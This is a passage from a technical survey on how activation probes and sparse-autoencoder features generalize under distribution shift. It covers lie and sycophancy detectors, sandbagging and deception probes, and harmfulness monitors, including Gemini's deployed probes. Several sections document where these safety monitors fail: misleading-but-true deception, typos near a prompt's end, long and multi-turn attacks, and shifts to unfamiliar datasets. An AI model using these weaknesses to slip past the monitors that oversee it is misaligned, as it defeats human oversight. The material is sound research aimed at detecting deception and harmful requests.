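They also built two datasets of lies. For the first, they asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, and they counted these replies as *sycophantic* lies. Each lie had a matching honest case with the same question and biography, in which the user preferred the answer the model had originally given.

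The second dataset used ordinary true and false statements, but the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labeled the true statements as lies because, under that instruction, the user expects false ones.

A *transfer matrix* gives the score for every combination of training set and test set. These are some of its main entries:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
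|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single-dataset probe |

The upper part of the matrix shows strong transfer. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four and on some existing tests of deception. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, a 2024 paper cited by Ying and colleagues, reports that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Levinstein and Herrmann's pessimism about supervised probes therefore looks too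 broad, at least for statements of fact.

But the probes almost completely missed sycophancy, and a change of concept doesn't explain why. The sycophancy label does record whether the model abandoned its first answer, not whether the reply is false. But Ying and colleagues got essentially the same results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On those questions, every sycophantic reply is wrong and every honest one is right, so a latent that tracked truth would have separated them.

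The results on expectation-inverted lies point to a different problem. The labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that still followed literal truth under the new prompt would score close to 0, and one that followed honesty in the user's sense would score close to 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that the instruction itself disrupted the separation. Poulis and colleagues found a related effect with a much milder prompt. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question lost accuracy in many layers.

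Training the model further can also move the directions apart. In another comparison, Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual datasets and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, which had learned only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their chat versions. For the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the probes were more strongly regularized, so this finding is less certain.

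### One direction for every domain

If a single probe can work on every dataset, as the last row of the matrix suggests, the poor transfer from facts to sycophancy doesn't prove that the model lacks a common direction. The training data may not have favored that direction over others that also fit the labels.

Ying and colleagues also found directions that work on fewer domains. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations by projection, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this several times, first for all domains and then for groups of domains, and then trained probes on one domain at a time. These single-domain probes still had high accuracy on their own domain but were near chance on the others. The same activations therefore contain many directions that agree with the labels for a domain such as empirical facts but differ in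 how far they transfer. Choosing among them resembles the choice between latents A and B in the waterbird example, except that these directions range from very narrow to very broad.

They also compared the angles between probe directions. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer scores, but a version that takes account of the test data explained 98%:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

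Here w_A is the direction of the transferred probe, w_B is that of a probe trained on the target dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Probe B nearly matches the labels there, so probe A does well if its scores correlate with B's. Probes whose directions look unrelated can therefore still transfer, since the directions may differ only along dimensions where the activations hardly vary. The correlation can't predict transfer to an unlabeled dataset, because training probe B requires labels.

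The joint probe is limited as evidence because Ying and colleagues tested it on new examples from the domains they had trained it on. A sum of several narrow directions could pass that test and still fail on a kind of lie absent from the training data, and they warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. They also suggest that the general direction may be such a combination. In a steering experiment on factual questions, most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

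Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a probe that tracked falsehood perfectly would not detect this kind of deception.

### Refitting probes on the new data

Retraining also helps locate the fault in deception probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B played a deceptive role. They tested it on two insider trading datasets, Report and Confirm, and one dataset about *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging.

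They then found the 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Using only these 100 dimensions out of 4,096, they trained new probes on each of the three target datasets and tested them on held-out examples. The new probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The model therefore still encoded information that separated honest from deceptive replies, in dimensions that were available when the first probe was trained. The first probe had put its weight on the wrong dimensions, which is a readout failure.

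The new probes may have learned a correlate instead, for example if the deceptive replies about insider trading mention different things from the honest ones. Yoo and Skapars ran a second experiment that partly answers this objection. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on the target dataset, but fitted the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. With about 15 components for Report and 14 for sandbagging, the scores rose to roughly 0.93 and 0.83. A correlate that exists only in the target data couldn't produce this rise, because the role-playing examples would give it no useful weight, but a correlate that both datasets share could. The selection also used target labels, so the result shows that a transferable probe exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it in advance.

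Choosing components that transfer was harder without target labels. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe the examples at both ends of each component and rate how likely the contrast was to generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on Report, recovering 78% of the gap between the original probe and the target-guided selection. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, recovering 25% of the gap. They used one model and one source dataset, so these proportions may not hold for others.

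The negation failure also seems to come from the earlier probes rather than the representations, as Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They trained and tested new probes on negated statements and found no loss of AUROC.

### Misspelled and rearranged statements

Haller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for other changes in wording. They studied ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They took some statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data and made others by joining each question in three question-answering benchmarks to a correct or incorrect answer. The benchmarks were MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning; and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

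The transformations were meant to preserve meaning, except for negation, which flips the label. They inserted one to five typing errors, added stray punctuation at intervals of 5 to 25 characters, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the text into French or Spanish. The study used three methods to separate true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and *P(True)*, which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

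They needed a common scale for such different changes, and chose *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Haller and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike the model's training data. They could check this assumption for the OLMo models, whose training data are public, by counting how often short sequences from each statement appeared in the data. Statements with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and using counts in place of perplexity led to the same conclusion.

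On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, but AUROC fell as the statements became less familiar. Haller and colleagues summarize the fall by the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity, with standardized values. The slope compares rates of decline and is not the number of AUROC points lost. For the neural-network probe on this model, the slope was −0.43 on Azaria and Mitchell's data, about −0.47 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU. Restricting MMLU to questions the model answered correctly raised the AUROC but didn't flatten the slope.

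Translation was an exception to the pattern, because it reduced AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Topic familiarity also didn't reliably protect against declines in AUROC. Questions on high-school world history had lower perplexity than those on sociology and a similar initial AUROC (0.83 and 0.80), but their slope was −2.04, compared with −0.57 for sociology. The history questions were also much longer.

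Unlike in the negation test, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each transformed dataset, so a direction learned from different data can't explain the decline. They therefore attribute the decline to the model's representations, which they argue depend on a statement's surface form.

### How much the retrained probes establish

The design used by Haller and colleagues rules out the simplest kind of readout failure, but not every kind. They chose the best layer for each probe using the original statements, then used that layer for the transformed ones, always at the last token. If the model needs more layers to interpret a misspelled statement, the information could appear after the probe's layer. This is realistic because Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question to the prompt made truth become linearly separable at a later layer, especially for arithmetic.

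A comparison between the neural-network probe and P(True) is also informative. These are the slopes for some of the models on Azaria and Mitchell's statements:

| Model | Retrained neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |

For the largest Llama model, the probe declined about four times as fast on one dataset as P(True), which is based on the model's own answers. P(True) also declined more slowly than the probe on the other three datasets. If the model had lost the distinction between true and false, P(True) should have declined just as fast as the probe. Some of the probe's decline must therefore reflect where and how it reads the activations, unless P(True) started from a much lower score, which would flatten its slope. For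 the 8-billion-parameter model, P(True) declined faster than the probe, so the case for damaged representations is stronger.

Most of the Gemma slopes were close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that representations degrade regardless of the model. However, a flat slope is evidence of robustness only if the probe worked well to begin with. Haller and colleagues make this point about Llama 3.2 1B, which they left out of their comparison of model sizes because its initial AUROC was only 0.59.

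The transformed text may also carry less information. Several typing errors can make a town's name unrecognizable, and machine translation can alter the claim. In that case even an ideal reader would do worse, as in Garg's experiment with noisy measurements. Haller and colleagues didn't report how well people could judge the transformed statements, so the share of the decline due to lost information is unknown.

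Their conclusion doesn't conflict with that of Yoo and Skapars, because the two pairs of datasets involve different kinds of shift. The deception datasets contain fluent text about new situations, and there the probe used the wrong one of several good candidate directions. Corrupted text may instead prevent the model from forming a clear representation at all.

Task difficulty can have a similar effect even when the text is clean. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only about 0.6 on these. True and false statements were still almost indistinguishable at the layer they examined when they plotted activations along the direction of a probe trained on the harder task. The model had learned where the individual cities were, but judging the statement also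 required it to count those in Germany and retain the total. They leave the comparison with the model's own answers to future work, so it isn't clear whether the model failed to count or counted correctly without encoding the result where the probe could use it.

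## Probes for harmful requests, tested on new datasets and matched pairs

A harmfulness probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a user's request is malicious. Running it takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations when it reads the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Training data for harmfulness probes usually combine several public collections of prompts, many of them entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A probe can then score well by detecting which collection a prompt came from, much as latent B scored well by detecting water.

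Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using the activations at the last token of the last layer. Each training set joined one benign collection to one malicious collection. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the probes on three new collections: Dolly, which contains ordinary instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. These are the results for two of the models, with Alpaca as the benign training set:

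| Model | Malicious training set | Same collections | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Wang and colleagues summarize the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points. Across all seven models, it fell by 56 to 99 points on the two harmful collections but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly.

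Each new collection has only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of harmful requests that the probe flags, and accuracy on Dolly is the share of ordinary requests that it does not flag. The probes classified most new prompts as benign. A general drop in scores can't be the whole explanation, because some ordinary prompts also scored above harmful ones, which a lower threshold would not fix. The Gemma probe in the last row flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so those Dolly prompts all scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, and the AUROC across the two collections cannot exceed 0.898. For six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

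### Changing one thing at a time

A new dataset differs from the old ones in topic, length and phrasing all at once, so we can't tell from a low score on it what the probe had learned. We can find out with counterfactual pairs. A *sensitivity test* changes only the concept and checks whether the latent changes too. An *invariance test* changes something else and checks whether the latent stays the same.

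Suppose one probe classifies a prompt as harmful whenever it contains the word "kill", and another does so whenever it begins with "How do I". The table shows their outputs before and after each edit.

| Edit | Correct answers | Word probe | Form probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill my neighbour?" becomes "How do I thank my neighbour?" | yes, no | yes, no | yes, yes |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I stop a Python process?" | no, no | yes, no | yes, yes |
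| "How do I stop a Python process?" becomes "Ways to stop a Python process" | no, no | no, no | yes, no |

The word probe passes the sensitivity test, where the neighbour is killed or thanked, but fails the invariance test that replaces "kill" with "stop". The form probe fails the sensitivity test and passes the invariance test. It is wrong about both prompts in the invariance test but still passes because the test only measures whether the answer changes. A probe that always gave the same answer would pass every invariance test. When the last edit changes the form instead of the word, the word probe passes and the form probe fails.

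Wang and colleagues used tests of both kinds. To test sensitivity, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that tracked harm would classify the new versions as benign, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them as malicious, depending on the model and the training data.

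GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent versions to remove the original phrasing. With Llama-3.1-8B and the AdvBench prompts, the probe correctly classified 96.0% of the paraphrased versions as benign, up from 20.6% before paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, meaning the way malicious prompts are typically phrased. But their probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, which would produce the same increase. Paraphrasing the harmful originals, which they did not do, would be more informative, because a probe that depended on phrasing would miss the paraphrases.

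XSTest also provides direct evidence that the probes reacted to particular words. This set of prompts includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Another control used no activations. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from how often each feature occurs in each class, on counts of single words and of two- and three-word sequences. On the original collections, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues, but it means that high accuracy on those collections is hardly evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than word patterns, because the floor, in Garg's sense, is usually close to 100%.

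Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the answers were 96.5% to 100% correct. They infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding, which would be a readout failure. The inference is plausible but incomplete, because they asked about the original prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, which the models might also classify correctly from phrasing alone. The question also gives the model more text to process, so the model may not have worked out the answer by the last token of the bare prompt, where the probe reads. Probes on the first and middle layers failed about as badly as those on the last.

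### Contrast sets and edited training data

Researchers used matched pairs of text before activation probes became common safety tools. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton applied them to tasks including natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). They added versions of existing examples, edited so that the correct label changed. A model trained on 500,000 original examples was 90.4% accurate on original test examples but only 54.3% on those with edited premises.

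They also compared two training sets of 8,300 examples. Replacing some of the originals with edited versions raised accuracy on edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and lowered accuracy on original examples from 77.8% to 73.5%. Some loss on the originals is expected if the model had benefited from a correlate there. A model that saw only the hypotheses, and so couldn't do the task properly, still scored 69% on the original test. It scored 44% after retraining on the combined data.

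*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used edits for testing instead. A *contrast set* is a group of inputs close to one test example, usually with different labels, that experts write by hand. *Consistency* is the share of contrast sets on which the model gets every example right, including the original. A model that gives the same answer to two inputs with opposite labels scores 50% for accuracy but zero for consistency.

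Across ten language datasets, scores were 5 to 26 points lower on the edited examples. A grammatical parser, for example, had to attach the phrase starting with "with" to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, which suggests that it relied mostly on the words before the phrase rather than on the phrase itself.

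Edited examples might also be harder, so Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets. On film reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6. On one reading-comprehension dataset, theirs fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so added difficulty may account for part of the model's drop there.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the examples would then reflect that model's mistakes. It also stresses that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model's boundary near an example is wrong, but they can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby input.

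The edits can change more than the concept. For example, "How to make a bread" is odd English, and a probe might react to the oddness. One check is to train a classifier to tell original sentences from edited ones, as Kaushik and colleagues did on their own data. If the classifier succeeds, the edits have left a trace that a model could use.

Edits can also change too little of the concept. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses the case where several features legitimately indicate the label but editors change only some of them. Suppose both the verb and the object help make a request harmful, but editors change only the verb. Each object then appears equally often with both labels, so it does little to help a model trained on the pairs predict the label. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal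 edits tend to be simplistic and propose looser rewrites with more varied language. Looser rewrites, however, make it harder to attribute a change in the latent to the concept alone. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, still use counterfactual text pairs to judge how well extracted latents match concepts.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Matched pairs test the differences their designer had in mind. Datasets also differ in ways that nobody has listed, and *leave-one-dataset-out* testing exposes a probe to those differences too. The researcher trains a probe on every dataset but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been the test set. Ordinary cross-validation also tests on unseen prompts, but its training data includes other prompts from the same datasets.

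*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the procedure to 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts included harmful requests and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material, such as emails, that a model processes for a user. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

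As in the waterbirds example, the probes seem to have relied on a feature that correlated with the label in training. A classifier trained on the same activations could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time, and eleven datasets contained only one class, so identifying the dataset was often enough to give the label. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it.

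To delete information about the dataset, Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted it and retrained the probe. Performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average. It rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of prompt injections and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the deleted directions apparently also carried information about harm. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried came close to eliminating the gap.

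In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) extended the procedure to 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, again with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five probe designs, of which two were linear and three were small neural networks that combined information from every token of the prompt.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
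| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Network, average of all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Network, attention (a learned weighting of tokens) | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Network, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

In ordinary cross-validation, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.998. The AUROC columns cover only the seven datasets that contain both classes, because AUROC is undefined for a dataset with one class. Accuracy covers all 29 datasets.

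David and colleagues conclude that the choice of left-out dataset mattered more than the choice of probe. The five designs' average accuracies lie within five points of one another, while a single design's accuracy varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. On an individual dataset, though, the designs could differ widely. On harmless requests to use software tools, the last-token probe was right 7.3% of the time and the attention network 99.5%. On one set of prompt injections, the last-token probe caught every attack, while the network that used the highest-scoring tokens caught 6.6%. Since the best design changed from one dataset to the next, a developer could not have used the averages to choose one for a new kind of prompt.

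Leave-one-dataset-out testing can only sample shifts between the datasets collected. Fomin notes that it understates the gap if the datasets were built by similar methods, and may overstate or understate it if they don't resemble real traffic. One of the 29 datasets consisted of harmless multi-turn conversations involving tools, and every probe design wrongly flagged more than 97% of them. If that dataset had not been included, the averages would have looked better even though the probes would still have had this flaw.

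### When the threshold fails and when the ranking fails

In a *threshold failure*, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. In a *ranking failure*, harmful prompts no longer reliably score above harmless ones. Resetting the threshold fixes only a threshold failure, and it requires data from the new distribution.

The two AUROC columns help separate these cases. The mean column computes AUROC within each dataset and averages the results, while the pooled column ranks the prompts from all seven together. Suppose one dataset has a harmless prompt scored 0.1 and a harmful one scored 0.3, and another has a harmless prompt scored 0.6 and a harmful one scored 0.8. Each dataset has a perfect AUROC of 1. In the pooled ranking, the harmful prompt at 0.3 falls below the harmless one at 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75, and no single threshold separates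 harmful from harmless prompts in both datasets. The attention network shows this pattern most clearly, followed by the network that averages all tokens, which has an AUROC of 0.844 within datasets and 0.747 pooled.

Ranking failures were common too. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each of the seven datasets so that the last-token probe would flag only 1% of its harmless prompts. The probe then caught 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, compared with 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation. It caught 93.5% in one dataset and under 3% in two others. (In those two, nearly all the prompts are malicious, so the threshold depends on relatively few harmless ones.)

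A probe can also fail while its AUROC stays high. In an invariance test, David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small typing errors in each prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. The last-token probe's AUROC only fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, but with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too many innocent users. The damage was concentrated in a few malicious prompts. The median score hardly moved, while the scores of the worst-affected 5% fell by about half the scale or more.

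Where the typos fell explains much of this. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect was below 15% of its original size. Most of the typos were near the end of the prompt, close to the token that the last-token probe uses. A neural network applied to the same token lost just as much, while every design that combined several tokens lost less than one point. With a typo in every second word, however, the network that averages all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the last-token probe lost 6.9.

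David and colleagues' most effective remedy for the last-token probe was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the prompt and read the activations at the end of that text. A probe retrained on those activations caught 98.7% of malicious prompts despite typos near the end of the prompts. On left-out datasets without typos, the same change raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%, so it fixed the problem with typos much better than the problem of generalizing to new datasets.

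They also checked whether the misspelled prompts kept their meaning by having a judge model compare the responses to 594 pairs of prompts. It found that the request had been understood in the same way in 94.6% of pairs. In the rest, the misspellings may have changed the meaning, so a change in score would not necessarily be an error.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues studied shifts that are bound to occur once a probe is deployed. Their probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very similar to requests for help with legitimate security work. Most training prompts were short. The long test prompts surrounded a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn tests used conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, along with similar conversations that stay innocent.

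| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, multi-turn | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
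| Highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. Attention can give the important tokens more weight, but it still computes an average, and its weighting was learned from short prompts. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless token to score highly by accident. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single harmless token is less likely to raise an alarm.

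The windowed probe, trained only on short prompts, came close to the error rates achieved by training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much. A better design can therefore sometimes replace training on shifted data, though here finding one depended on understanding why the old design failed.

Multi-turn conversations were harder. The training data included them but not long prompts, yet the selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. A linear probe that used a moving average missed only 5.4%, but it flagged 75.4% of the harmless conversations. These false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had about 61 harmless conversations. The rates are therefore rough, since each conversation changes them by 1.6 points.

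All these figures depend on each probe's threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate validation data to minimize a weighted sum of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and the rate of missed attacks, with the false-alarm rate weighted ten times as heavily. The validation data contained no long prompts or multi-turn conversations. The table therefore can't show whether a probe failed because its threshold didn't suit the new data or because it scored attacks below ordinary traffic, although it does show how the probes would perform if a company kept the original thresholds.

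Another remedy is to use the probe alone for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. When 8% of prompts were sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either model alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that multi-turn conversations and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards remain only partly solved. They also tested only user inputs, so their results don't cover harmful content that first appears in the model's reply.

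### Choosing a probe by its test score

A test set is no longer a fair sample of new conditions once it has been used to choose between probes, because part of the chosen probe's score comes from luck on those examples. In his comparison of four models, Fomin tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training, but he chose the layer and token position by their average score across the left-out datasets. The reported scores are therefore probably somewhat too high.

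Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and guarded against this by keeping the probe with the lowest error on the validation data, which came from a different distribution from the test data. One of the other 99 often did much better on the test, but they had no legitimate way to identify it beforehand. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also improved the validation error more than the test error, and they suspect that some of the early progress came from selecting lucky runs. They made their final choice of the windowed design after comparing the designs on the test data, so its figures may be slightly optimistic too.

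Contrast sets can stop working as tests in the same way. Gardner and colleagues recommend that dataset designers keep similar edits out of the training data, because a model could learn a simple rule from the edits and pass the test without learning the concept.

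## Sparse-autoencoder features on new text and adversarial inputs

The harmfulness probes went wrong partly because they learned which label went with which dataset. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can't learn that pairing. But people name its features from examples, and a name that fits one collection of text may not fit another.

An SAE takes the activations h from one layer of a model and computes a list of feature activations, z:

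z = φ(W h + b)

W and b are learned weights, and φ sets most of the entries to zero. In a ReLU SAE, φ replaces negative values with zero, while in a Top-K SAE it keeps only the K largest values. A second set of weights then reconstructs h from z. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the number of active features small, but the objective has no term for matching human concepts.

Features get their names after the autoencoder is trained, based on the passages in some corpus where each feature is most active. Often a language model describes what those passages have in common, and another model tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active. The name is therefore a hypothesis about how the feature behaves on that corpus, and mostly on the passages where it is most active.

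### One neuron, several names

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described the problem before researchers applied SAEs to language models. They studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who had looked at only one corpus would have confidently given the neuron a clear name.

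Each neuron examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in the activation space, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. A coherent list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a particular concept.

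Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and so share a topic. In another corpus, a different group of neighbouring sentences is furthest along the same direction.

SAE features might be cleaner units than these neurons and random directions, but they are named the same way. Checking a name on fresh examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result depends on how the examples are sampled. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for features that represent a word's first letter in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most specific feature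 that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A language model wrote a rule for this feature that had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of reflecting their true proportions, which can change the F1 score substantially. Suppose a rule matches 90% of the tokens that activate a feature and 5% of the rest. In a sample with equal numbers of activating and non-activating tokens, its F1 is 0.92. If only 4% of the vocabulary activates the feature, the same rule produces more false matches than correct ones, and its F1 falls to 0.58.

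### Translated and altered text

A feature might be a good detector even if its name is poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected that features close to human concepts would help probes in difficult conditions, including distribution shift. For each task, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baseline was a logistic regression on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

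The researchers trained SAE probes and baseline probes on ordinary data for eight tasks, then tested them on 300 shifted examples per task. For three tasks, they changed the language of the text. For three others, about historical figures, they altered the spelling of the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, more extreme versions of grammar and logical inference tests. The SAE probes often generalized worse than the baseline. This is a readout failure, because both kinds of probe started from the same activations, which still contained usable information that the SAE probes missed.

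Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations, that the probes might have included irrelevant features that happened to predict the training labels, or that the features might have been relevant but not robust. To test the first, they took three tasks where the SAE probes did badly and had language models describe the top eight features and rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

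The second explanation fits one of these tasks well. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the best feature was described as "mentions of living rooms". On its own, this feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

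The feature should have activated on the French text if its name is "mention of a living room", but not if its name is "the English phrase 'living room'". Both names fit an English corpus equally well, so the usual examples gave no reason to prefer the narrower one.

A feature can also predict a label for reasons unrelated to the concept. One feature separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Inspecting the feature revealed this difference, which counts in favour of SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression revealed it too.

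### Perfect ranking at the wrong threshold

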